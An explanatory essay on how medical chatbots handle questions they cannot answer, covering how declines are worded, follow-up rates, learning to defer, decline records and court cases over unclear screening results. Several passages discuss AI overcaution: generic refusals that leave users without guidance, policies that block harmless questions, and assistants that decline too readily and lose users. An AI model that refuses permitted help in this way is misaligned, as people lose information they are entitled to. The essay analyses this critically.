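People who consult a chatbot may not reach the right answer even when the chatbot can produce it. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, describe a randomised study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. When researchers gave the medical scenarios directly to the chatbots, they identified the condition in 94.9% of them. People using the same chatbots identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), these people did no better than a control group that had no help from the models.

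The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in spring 2024, so the figures may not apply to current assistants. A user may also miss the right answer, either by leaving out a symptom the model needs or by not recognising the right condition when the model mentions it. Better questions from the model could solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

The closest later study supports the value of asking questions, though it is not a replication. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four versions interviewed users about their symptoms, and the fifth let users lead the conversation. Among cases diagnosed by a health professional, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average, where an accurate result had the right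 condition among the assistant's top five suggestions. The study did not measure what users concluded from those suggestions, so the second problem may remain.

The order of information in a reply matters too, because people may not read to the end. Hua and colleagues quote ChatGPT's July 2026 response to someone who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. It began with possible causes and advice about fluids and bland food, then listed warning signs, and asked about other medical conditions only at the end. A person with diabetes who had skipped an insulin injection might have stopped reading before that question.

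Hua and colleagues tested three models on four such cases. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the models were given a short instruction to ask questions first, this happened in none. The test was small and did not measure how far real users read, but it is a good reason to put the most important sentence of a decline first.

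That sentence also has to be easy to understand. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots advise patients on where to seek care, cites a survey published in 2006 in which 36% of US adults had basic or lower health literacy. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found in interviews that people tend to treat such tools as sources of information and make the final decision themselves. An assistant that declines to judge a symptom should therefore still give users the information they need to decide whether to seek care.

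### Why disclaimers are not enough

Models now rarely add a medical disclaimer to their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) searched replies to 500 medical questions for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of replies with such a statement fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, to an average of 0.97% for four models from 2025. They did not count advice to see a doctor, so the fall does not mean that models stopped giving it.

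For medical images, the paper reports that the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 average does not match the paper's own data. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its replies, depending on the type of image. A simple average across the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical reply, adapted to how serious the case is. Whatever its value as a legal defence, a fixed disclaimer, like a refusal based on policy, contains no information about the particular case. An assistant can truthfully say "I am not a doctor" whether its answer is well founded or a guess. If it says that the photo is too blurred to judge, the user learns what is wrong and what might help.

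### The parts of a useful decline

This evidence, together with laboratory practice, suggests six parts for a decline. The table lists them in an order that puts the action first.

| Part of the reply | What supports it |
|---|---|
| What to do next, and by when | Evidence that patients often follow clear advice even if they misread a result; the deadline rests on analogy with laboratory follow-up |
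| What the assistant did not judge | Analogy with laboratory reports |
| Why it did not judge it | Evidence that reasons make rare declines more acceptable; analogy for any effect on health decisions |
| That no answer does not mean no disease | Evidence that patients and clinicians misread missing or unclear answers; no evidence that the sentence alone prevents this |
| What is still known about the risk | Analogy with the thyroid categories, which come with a cancer risk |
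| What would change the advice | Analogy with the safety-net advice that doctors give |

The warning that a decline does not rule out disease is easy to omit. *Information given by websites selling home self-sampling COVID-19 tests* found that only 8 of 23 websites explained that a negative test did not rule out infection. But the warning is not enough on its own, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had confirmed something very similar and still missed more treatments. It should come with an instruction that users can follow even if they haven't understood the warning.

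The evidence for giving a reason is also limited. *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests* reports an online experiment that did not tell people why the tests miss infections. The paper suggests that an explanation might have helped them understand why a result can be unreliable, but the experiment did not test this.

If there is a reliable figure for the risk, the assistant should give it as a frequency, such as 3 people in 100, because people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Often it will have no such figure, because nobody has checked its estimates at low probabilities, but it can still say which facts raise or lower the risk. It should avoid reassuring people by telling them what others do. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India used a chatbot that presented its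 advice as what their colleagues did. When the right answer was unclear, this framing made them worse at telling good advice from bad. One participant said she would believe advice if another health worker followed it.

Safety-net advice tells a patient what to watch for, how soon to act and where to go if things change. Doctors commonly give it when they send someone home without a firm diagnosis, and the European rules for self-tests require instructions on what to do after an indeterminate result. None of the experiments above tested it in a chat. It could delay care if a user took the warning signs to mean that they could wait until one appeared. If the user already needs an appointment, the advice should present the signs as reasons to go sooner.

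### Four replies about the changing mole

The table shows a poor reply to the woman who asked whether to see a doctor about her changing mole, and a better reply for each of the three situations.

| Situation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Any of the three (poor reply) | I'm sorry, but I can't assess this mole. I'm an AI, not a medical professional. If you are concerned, please consult a healthcare provider. |
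| The photo is blurred | Please have a doctor look at this mole within the next two weeks. I can't judge it because your photo is out of focus, and that doesn't mean the mole is harmless. Many changing moles are harmless, but getting darker and wider can be a sign of skin cancer. You can send a sharper photo taken in daylight, but keep the appointment whatever I say about it. If the mole bleeds, forms a crust or grows quickly, ask to be seen sooner. |
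| The features are borderline | Please have a doctor look at this mole within the next two weeks. Your photo is clear, but the mole has some features of a harmless mole and some of a skin cancer, so I can't tell which it is. Another photo won't settle this. The doctor can examine the mole through a magnifying instrument and may remove it for testing. Don't wait for it to change again. If it bleeds, forms a crust or grows quickly, ask to be seen sooner. |
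| A policy forbids diagnosis | Please have a doctor look at this mole within the next two weeks. I'm not allowed to say what a mole is from a photo. You would have got this reply whatever the photo showed, so it doesn't mean that your mole looks harmless or dangerous. But you told me that it has become darker and wider over three months, and a change like that needs an examination. If it bleeds, forms a crust or grows quickly, ask to be seen sooner. |

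The poor reply is accurate and polite, but "if you are concerned" leaves her to decide whether to be concerned, which is what she was asking. She also can't tell from the reply whether a better photo would help.

The three better replies begin with the same sentence because the reason to see a doctor is the change she described, which does not depend on the photo. The physicians who set the correct answers for the ChatGPT Health study judged that someone with a growing mole should see a doctor within weeks. "Two weeks" is more specific, and a developer should have doctors check it against local guidelines and waiting times.

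In the blurred-photo reply, the assistant tells her to keep the appointment because a second, sharper photo might produce a reassuring answer, and she might then cancel even though the mole has grown. *Exploring the impact of the reclassification of a hereditary cancer syndrome gene* mentions a patient who made a similar mistake, stopping treatment after a laboratory downgraded a genetic variant.

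These replies are illustrations, and a developer should test them on users before adopting them. Satisfaction ratings would probably favour a confident answer. It would be better to ask users what they think the reply says about their mole, what they plan to do and by when, and then find out whether they did it.

### Would such replies alarm people or amount to medical advice?

A company might object that mentioning cancer will frighten users, most of whom have nothing seriously wrong. The review *Couples experiences of receiving uncertain results following prenatal microarray or exome sequencing* found that uncertain variants often added to stress because parents had expected the test to give them answers. But in two of the studies it covered, parents also complained of getting too little information, in part because professionals had held some back for fear of upsetting them.

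Reactions to uncertain results are not always negative. In *Clinical providers' experiences with returning results from genomic sequencing*, clinicians reported that many people responded positively or neutrally to uncertain variants, especially families whose earlier tests had found no diagnosis, though a few people read too much into the result. *Patient perspectives on variant reclassification after cancer susceptibility testing* found that learning of a revised result did people little harm, though many were confused about it or could not remember it.

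These patients had professionals involved in their care, but someone who reads a chatbot's reply alone at night may have nobody to ask. This is a good reason to mention that many changing moles are harmless, and to avoid describing cancer in more detail than the decision requires. It is a weaker reason to give the generic reply, which leaves a worried user to imagine the worst and may lead an unworried user to do nothing. If an assistant also sends warnings about harmless freckles, better wording won't solve the problem, because the assistant should have answered those users instead.

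The other objection is correct that telling someone to see a doctor within two weeks is medical advice. But telling her to consult a healthcare provider is also medical advice, and it omits the information she needs to follow that advice. A company can still allow advice on urgency while ruling out diagnosis, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health.

The borderline reply is harder to reconcile with a ban on diagnosis, because saying that a mole has some features of skin cancer gives part of a diagnosis. A company with such a ban could use the policy reply instead. The user would not learn why another photo won't help, but she would still know what to do and by when. A policy that forbade even that advice would also stop an assistant from telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

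## What should happen after an assistant declines?

The woman with the changing mole has now read a clear reply telling her to see a doctor within two weeks, but nobody has examined the mole. A laboratory can often run a second test on a sample it already has, whereas a chat assistant usually relies on the user to take the next step. How much the assistant can do itself depends on why it declined.

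### What the assistant can do and what it can only recommend

| Situation | Next step | Can the assistant carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Ask for it | Yes, if the user knows the answer |
| The photo is unusable | Request a better one and explain what to change | Partly: it can check the new photo, but the user has to take it |
| The evidence does not settle the question | Run a second, different check | Only with access to another tool or the user's records |
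| No further check would help, or the question is out of scope or forbidden | Hand over to a clinician with a summary | It can write the summary, but can send it only to a clinic that has agreed to receive it |
| There are signs of an emergency | Direct the user to emergency care | Usually not: the user or someone nearby has to call or go |

Emergency signs take priority over everything else in the table. If a message suggests a stroke, the assistant should tell the user to call an ambulance before it asks for anything.

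A missing fact is the easiest problem to fix, but users can't always supply it. *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (Lesaca, 2026) gives kidney function and stage of pregnancy as examples of what a medical AI should notice is missing. Most pregnant users know how many weeks pregnant they are. Few people know their kidney function, so asking them for it amounts to recommending a blood test. Requests for better photos also need a limit, like the limits on repeat smears and retinal photos.

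Asking the same model again is a poor second check because it can repeat its mistake. When a tumour's HER2 protein stain is equivocal, a laboratory counts copies of the HER2 gene instead of repeating the stain. An assistant that declines to assess a mole would likewise need a new kind of evidence, such as an older photo of the mole or an assessment from software built for skin images.

A general assistant usually has nobody to hand the user over to, but the user can still take a summary to an appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with 802 US users of the Google Health app. The agent gathered background, drew up a prioritised list of questions for the clinician and wrote a summary. In a later survey, which 460 people answered, 73.8% of the agent's users felt prepared for the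 visit, about 17 percentage points more than in the control group. The agent was for people preparing for an appointment, so the trial doesn't show whether having a summary makes people more likely to book one.

### The cost rule when some people don't follow up

The basic cost rule charges a fixed penalty d for declining, which assumes that everyone takes the next step. Suppose only a share f of users do. Everyone still bears the delay and inconvenience, and anyone who has the disease but doesn't follow up becomes a missed case. The cost of declining is then:

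d + (1 − f) × p × C_FN

Declining is better than answering "no disease" when p is above d/(f × C_FN). It is better than answering "disease" when p is below (C_FP − d)/(C_FP + (1 − f) × C_FN). The table uses the same costs as before: 100 for a missed case, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a decline.

| Share who follow up | Probabilities at which declining is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% to 80% |
| 90% | 1.1% to 27% |
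| 75% | 1.3% to 13% |
| 50% | 2% to 7% |
| 21% or less | None |

The upper limit falls steeply as soon as a few people drop out. This is why declining became worse than a warning in the earlier example of the inconclusive CT scan, once nearly half of the patients skipped the further examination.

These costs are invented, and the calculation generously assumes that clinicians reach the right answer for everyone who follows up and that everyone follows direct advice to seek care. The second assumption is untrue. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, linked calls to NHS 111, England's non-emergency medical helpline, with records of urgent care in London. The helpline advised going to an emergency department in 137,897 cases. The patient went there first in 42% of them and contacted another urgent service first in 23%. The records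 show no further contact in the other 34%, though they don't cover daytime visits to a family doctor.

Let g be the share of people who follow direct advice. The cost of answering "disease" rises by (1 − g) × p × C_FN, and the upper limit of the band becomes (C_FP − d)/(C_FP + (g − f) × C_FN). If g is 66%, roughly the share of those Londoners who contacted any service, and f is still 50%, declining is best between 2% and 19%. If g is also 50%, the upper limit returns to 80%. The case against declining depends on how much more often people act on direct advice than on a decline. Opening a decline with a clear instruction may remove much of that difference, but it would not prevent harm to people who ignore both.

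Estimates of g vary widely. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* puts compliance with digital triage advice at 57% to 67.5%. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, report much lower figures from a free public website that offers a questionnaire and a chatbot version. Among survey respondents who had been advised to go to the emergency room, only 23.7% of chatbot users and 10.5% of questionnaire users intended to go. Only 31% of chatbot users and 6% of questionnaire users answered the survey, and the authors work for the company that runs the site.

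People follow advice to stay at home more readily. On the same website, 85% of chatbot users who were told to look after themselves intended to do so, and in London 83% of callers given the same advice had no further recorded contact. False reassurance is therefore more likely to change what someone does than a correct warning is.

Most economic studies of AI eye screening don't model different follow-up rates for AI and human grading. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* found only two that did.

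### Does a faster result bring people back?

Eye clinics have compared follow-up after AI screening with follow-up after slower human reading. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023) covers 2,243 adults with diabetes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows how many of those who needed a referral went to the university's eye institute.

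| How the photos were read | Time to result | Patients referred | Seen at the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software | Within 48 hours | 279 | 99 (35.5%) |
| By people | Up to 7 days | 117 | 14 (12.0%) |
| By software and people in two steps | Up to 7 days | 103 | 12 (11.7%) |

The threefold difference probably overstates the effect of speed, because the comparison counts only visits to the institute. Of the 279 patients with a positive software result, 69.2% saw an ophthalmologist somewhere within 90 days, so about half of those who followed up went elsewhere. A change in where family doctors sent their patients would have affected the comparison.

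*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) rates the Bay Area study as being at serious risk of bias. Human reading came first in that study, for 18 months from September 2019, which included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Across six studies, Leigh and colleagues found that people were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening, but results varied greatly, and several programmes had also added reminders, phone calls or education.

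A trial in Rwanda, described in the same review, isolated the effect of giving patients their results sooner. All 275 participants had retinopathy that needed a referral. Half, chosen at random, got their results immediately, and the rest got them three to five days later by text message and phone. In the first group, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% in the second. The difference of about 12 percentage points only just reached statistical significance.

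A definite finding may make patients more likely to seek follow-up care. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned young people with diabetes to AI screening or an ordinary referral for an eye examination. Of the 25 whom the software found to have signs of disease, 16 (64%) went to an eye specialist, compared with 18 of the 83 (22%) given an ordinary referral. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026), T.Y. Alvin Liu, who led a later study of the same kind of screening, offers an explanation: patients with a result are "not being asked to attend an appointment because they may have something wrong".

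An assistant that declines asks people to seek care without giving them a result. The Rwandan trial excluded unreadable photos, and Wolf and colleagues had no unreadable photos, so neither trial shows that a fast decline works as well as a fast positive result. The two-step route in the Bay Area, whose referrals included patients with unreadable photos, had the lowest attendance of the three.

Some programmes contact patients to arrange follow-up. *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging* describes a New York programme that advised patients with an indeterminate result to follow up as if they had severe disease. A call centre tried up to three times to book the appointment. An earlier US programme in Leigh and colleagues' review also referred patients whose photos were unreadable, and staff phoned referred patients within two weeks to schedule a visit. A third of referred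 patients had attended after three months and 55% after a year, compared with 19% of earlier patients who had an ordinary referral.

In *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia*, by contrast, some patients saw only the word "ungradable" on a website, and family doctors disagreed about whether to refer such patients or repeat the photos. In the Australian programme described in *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, staff could reach only 15 of the 28 people they had referred, and nine of those 15 had gone. The most common reason for not going was forgetting that they had been told to. An assistant could at least remind people to go.

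### Software that learns when to hand over

If a clinician is available, the system has to decide which cases to refer. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes CoDoC, a system in which a second program uses the first program's confidence score for a medical image to either accept its prediction or send the case to a clinician. This approach, which researchers call learning to defer, differs from a fixed confidence threshold because the second program also learns how well the clinicians do. It can therefore accept the first program's prediction on a difficult case if the clinicians would probably do worse.

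Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI and the unaided radiologists were each about 92% accurate, and radiologists with AI help were barely more accurate. A program that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist also scored 92%, so ordinary deferral did not improve accuracy. When the program could also choose a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

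In the wildlife experiment described earlier, people did worse when they saw a guess from a model that had deferred. Sun and colleagues' result suggests that a guess can help if the system shows it only where guesses have helped before. Their program did just as well when given only the type of abnormality as when also given the AI's output, and adding the image made it less accurate. It had apparently learned whether the person or the AI was better at each kind of finding. A developer might therefore start with a list of question types that always go to a person.

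The evidence is still thin. Sun and colleagues had to merge the radiologists' opinions into one average reader, which a real clinic can't consult, and they simulated the effect of AI help in their two larger datasets.

Handing over fewer cases can also mean missing more disease. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) sent doctors only the eye photos that software had flagged. For diabetic retinopathy, the doctors reviewed about 8% of the images, but sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%.

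### When an AI takes the history and a physician decides

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a chat system built by Google researchers that always defers to a physician. It questions the patient but may not give a diagnosis or any personal advice, and a second program checks each message for advice before the patient sees it. At the end of the conversation, g-AMIE writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits both, then either sends the message or arranges a consultation.

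The researchers tested g-AMIE with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same rules.

| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without personal advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
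| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Reviewing a case from g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. But the researchers acknowledge that the trial probably underestimates the clinicians, who weren't used to working under these rules. The physician's review was also a limited safeguard. Edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. g-AMIE also asked about only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important. Reviewers often had to add advice to seek more urgent care, and that advice may come too late if a physician reads the note hours later. A system like this needs a separate, immediate route for emergencies.

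Real patients have used a related system, AMIE, which may tell them about possible diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one, but on three occasions spoke to the patient to check a symptom, explain when to seek emergency care or correct an error. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health problems and pregnancy.

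The clinicians received a transcript and a summary before each appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they said they had not had a chance to read either. A handover can therefore fail even when a good summary reaches the right person, and counting the messages sent would not reveal that failure.

A much larger trial suggests that a short report is more likely to succeed. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot called PreA alone, use it with staff help, or not use it before seeing a specialist. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on PreA's report. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used PreA alone than when they had not used it (3.14 minutes versus 4.41 minutes).

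The specialists rated PreA's reports far more useful for coordinating care than the control reports. The control reports were a weak comparison, because they contained only the patient's age and sex, as *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* points out. Tao and colleagues did not test whether patients recovered better. All of these patients already had a specialist to see, whereas someone whom a general assistant has just declined to answer may not have a doctor at all.

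### The cost of sending everyone to a doctor

Health services could not absorb the demand if an assistant avoided all of this by telling every user to see a doctor. If ChatGPT sent 1% of the 40 million people who ask it about health each day to a doctor they would not otherwise have seen, they would need 400,000 extra appointments a day. Emergency departments already see many people who don't need to be there. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) found that 11% of patients in one English region went to an emergency department after the helpline had advised them to look after themselves or seek primary care.

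The people who most need an answer may be the least able to act on a referral. According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Among those users, 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same of not having a regular provider. In a Gallup survey that PBS describes, about four in ten wanted help outside business hours. "See your doctor" is of little use to someone who has no doctor or is asking at midnight. The assistant should offer a second option, such as a free clinic or a nurse helpline, and say which problems can safely wait until morning.

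Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. Many of them probably had no need to, so this figure isn't a valid estimate of 1 − f. But it does show that a developer can't assume a doctor will address what the assistant leaves unanswered.

Users can also take their question to a less careful tool. Developers set such different limits that one model may confidently answer a question another refuses. Direct evidence on how often people switch after a decline is lacking, but the scoping review of symptom checkers found that people often ignored emergency advice because they thought the software was too cautious. An assistant that declines too readily may therefore lose the users it is meant to protect, and its developers would see from its records only that those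 users left.

### What to record

Laboratories count unsatisfactory samples and can use the figures to improve. *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Bay Area programme gave its staff further training and sent clinics reports on their camera use. The share of readable photos rose from 62.3% to 71.2% in a year. Developers could keep similar records of when their assistants decline to answer.

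| What to record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Rate of declining, by reason | A jump in unusable photos after an app update, or a policy that blocks harmless questions |
| Rate of declining, by user group | Worse service for older people, for people with darker skin or in some languages |
| Share resolved | Declines that lead nowhere |
| Time to resolution | Referrals to services with long waits |
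| Serious disease found later, after declines and after answers | Harmful delay, or false reassurance |

An overall rate can hide large differences. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* reports that 75.7% of 13,923 eye examinations were readable, but the yearly figure for individual clinics ranged from 65.7% to 92.7%, and older patients' photos were unreadable more often. The rate also depends on who grades the images. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share of images that graders called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%. A developer should therefore keep separate figures for each version of its model.

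A decline should count as resolved only when someone has given the judgement the user originally needed. Clicking on a link to a clinic isn't enough. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports this kind of follow-up for 3,567 people whose first photos were unreadable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it and 28.4% had unreadable photos again. By this measure, 71.6% of cases were resolved, and the remaining people needed something other than another photo.

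Numbers alone won't show whether the assistant was right to decline. Lesaca suggests asking, for each refusal, whether the question lacked information, whether the risk was high, and whether the tool identified what was missing and redirected the person safely. Clinicians could ask these questions about a random sample of declines. They should also review a sample of answers, because a company that tracks only declines can improve its figures by letting the model guess.

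### Who can check on the user?

When a laboratory can't read a smear, the report usually goes to the clinician who ordered the test. No clinician ordered the chat about the mole, so the user is the only person certain to know that the assistant declined. The company that runs the assistant is the only other party with a record of it.

The simplest check is a follow-up in the chat. With the user's permission, the assistant could ask two weeks later whether a doctor has examined the mole and, if not, why not. The answer would help show whether the user forgot and needs a reminder, or couldn't afford the visit and needs a cheaper option. The company wouldn't have to contact a clinic, but it would have to keep a sensitive record for at least two weeks. Some users won't want to allow that, and many others won't reply.

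A clinic or health service that offers its own assistant can book the appointment and check whether the patient came. Brodeur and colleagues reviewed patients' records eight weeks after the visit and found that the two patients who had missed their appointments had later seen a doctor and come to no harm. The patients had given written consent and authorised the use of their health information, and hospital staff removed identifying details from the transcripts before Google received them.

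Researchers can sometimes measure follow-up without contacting anyone. Nakubulwa and colleagues used helpline and hospital records that an NHS body had linked and de-identified, with approval from the officials responsible for patient confidentiality. These records show how many people followed the advice, but the researchers can't help someone who didn't, because they don't know who that person is. Linking the records also depends on a shared patient number, which a private chatbot normally lacks. Marecka and colleagues' website collected anonymous data and had no link to any health system, so the researchers could only ask people what they intended to do.

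Privacy law affects who can carry out a closer check, though it doesn't rule one out. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets a clinic share information with another clinic for treatment. It generally doesn't cover a company whose assistant people use on their own, so the company's promises, consumer protection law and state rules matter more. In the European Union, health data have special protection, and a company would normally need the user's explicit consent to store them for a follow-up message or send them to a doctor.

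A developer could ask for that consent when the assistant declines, since the reason for asking is obvious then, and offer separate choices: a reminder, a summary sent to a named clinic, or neither. People should still be able to use the assistant anonymously, since some will describe an embarrassing symptom only if nobody can trace it to them. If the woman with the mole chooses neither and closes the chat, the developer should count her case as unresolved, because it cannot know whether she saw a doctor.

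## When have courts found fault over unclear test results?

A patient harmed after an unclear result generally cannot sue a US laboratory just for breaking the CLIA rules, because only the government enforces those. She can sue for negligence, but she must show that the laboratory or doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it by falling below a reasonable standard, and caused her actual harm by doing so. *Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2020), a decision of the US District Court for the District of South Carolina, divides causation into two parts: the injury would not have happened without the carelessness, and it was a foreseeable consequence.

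The patient normally has to show that each element of the claim is more likely than not. When results are unclear, breach and causation are usually the hard elements to prove, because "we cannot tell" may have been the correct report, and often nobody knows what a second test would have found.

### Reporting a doubtful smear as normal

Sandra Penney, Helen Palmer and Lesley Cannon had four cervical smears between 1989 and 1992 under England's national screening programme. Screeners in Kent reported all four as negative. All three women later developed invasive cancer and had hysterectomies. They sued the health authority and won, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999, reported 2000).

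The Court of Appeal said the trial judge had to decide what was on the slide, whether a careful screener could have missed it, and whether a competent screener who saw it could have called the slide negative. The first is a question of fact, which the judge must decide even if the experts disagree.

Experts on both sides agreed that Mrs Penney's slide showed four or five groups of inflamed cells and was not normal. The health authority's experts thought a screener at the time could be excused for calling it negative. But nobody explained how a screener could have told harmless inflammation from precancer. The trial judge concluded that the screener had no basis for ruling out precancer and should have reported the slide as at least borderline, the programme's category for changes of uncertain significance.

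The phrase "absolute confidence" entered the case when the judge asked Elizabeth Hudson, one of the health authority's own experts, whether a screener should pass a slide on if they had anything less than absolute confidence that it was normal. She said yes. The Court of Appeal called the phrase shorthand for an approach that all the experts had endorsed. The standard applies only to the slide, so a screener can be sure that it contains nothing suspicious and still miss a cancer whose cells the spatula did not reach.

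English courts normally clear a professional if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same, provided their opinion is logical. The trial judge found the opinion of the health authority's experts illogical because they excused the screener while accepting a standard that the screener had not met. Expert opinion on another slide, one of Mrs Palmer's, ranged from an urgent referral to a normal result. The Court of Appeal took this disagreement as a further sign that no screener could safely treat the cells as harmless.

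The health authority argued that referring every doubtful smear would overload the system. The court's reasoning was similar to the cost rule: a false negative could be fatal, whereas an unnecessary referral would at worst cause anxiety and another smear. The Department of Health had supported the appeal, at an estimated cost of £500,000, because it feared the ruling would require unattainable accuracy (Dyer, 1999, *Health authority loses cervical smear appeal*). The judges stressed that their decision covered only these four slides, which contained obvious abnormalities. They also stressed that developing cancer after a negative smear does not prove negligence. National standards allowed for screeners missing 5–15% of abnormal smears. The ruling settled only the question of breach, because the trial judge had not yet dealt with causation.

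### The Irish case and the fear for screening

Twenty years later, the same phrase caused alarm in Ireland. Ruth Morrissey had smears in 2009 and 2012 under CervicalCheck, the national screening programme, and both came back negative. In 2014 she learned that she had cervical cancer. A review that year found that both reports were wrong, but nobody told her until 2018, the year her cancer returned and became terminal. She and her husband sued the two laboratories and the Health Service Executive (HSE), which ran the programme. In May 2019 the High Court awarded them about €2.15 million. The table shows the court's findings, as set out in *In pursuit of absolute confidence* (Reilly, 2020).

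| Slide and issue | What the High Court found | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, Quest Diagnostics: abnormal cells | A competent screener should have seen them | Yes |
| 2012, Medlab Pathology: abnormal cells | They were hard to tell from normal cells, so a careful screener could have missed them | No |
| 2012, Medlab Pathology: adequacy of the sample | Medlab did not test it by the proper method | Yes |

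In the case in the bottom row, a laboratory reported an uninterpretable result as an answer. According to RTÉ, the judge found that with a proper check, Medlab would probably have reported the slide as inadequate and Mrs Morrissey would have had another test within months. An expert witness put the minimum for an adequate slide at 5,000 cells, the same as in US laboratories (The Irish Times' *Cervical screening expert tells of 'missed opportunity'*). That figure came from the witness's evidence and was not a finding by the court.

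The Supreme Court of Ireland dismissed the main appeals in March 2020. It held that negligence still depends on the ordinary Irish test for professionals, which comes from the 1989 case Dunne. Under that test, a professional is negligent if they did something that no equally qualified colleague would have done while taking ordinary care. The expert evidence showed that a competent screener would not report a clear result without absolute confidence that the sample was adequate and contained nothing suspicious. This standard of absolute confidence therefore came from the profession, and the court applied it only to cervical screening.

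Many doctors had taken the High Court's ruling to mean that every error was negligence, and medical bodies warned of unnecessary tests and procedures. One private laboratory told doctors it would stop processing smears, citing the ruling and "recent controversies" (Business Post's *Private lab refuses to process smear tests after High Court ruling*). The HSE accepted that a screener should not pass a doubtful slide as negative, but its lawyer said it worried that a legal test of absolute confidence could spread to other decisions, such as the choice of drugs (The Irish Times' *People screening for cancer should not be 'frightened of the courts'*).

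The Chief Justice answered that screeners in the United Kingdom already worked to this standard and their programmes had not become unworkable, as Irish Legal News reports in *Supreme Court*. He also noted that the High Court had cleared Medlab of negligence for missing the abnormal cells in 2012, so an error alone was clearly not enough to establish negligence.

The British experience is good evidence that the standard is workable, but not that its wording is harmless. Marie Culliton of the Academy of Clinical Science and Laboratory Medicine told Reilly that Irish screeners would not call a smear negative if they had any doubts, but would not normally equate "no doubt" with "absolute confidence". Lawsuits also create pressure in one direction only. A laboratory that calls too many slides inadequate is unlikely to be sued, because an unnecessary repeat smear seldom harms a woman enough for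 her to sue.

### Reporting a gene variant as uncertain

A laboratory can also be accused of reporting uncertainty when it should have given an answer. In December 2005 a four-month-old boy in South Carolina began to have seizures. His neurologist suspected Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that usually comes from a fault in the SCN1A gene. Other drugs had failed and the diagnosis was uncertain, so he prescribed carbamazepine, which doctors are advised not to use in Dravet syndrome. A geneticist ordered a test of the gene. In June 2007 the laboratory, Athena Diagnostics, reported a variant of unknown significance. The boy died after a seizure in January 2008.

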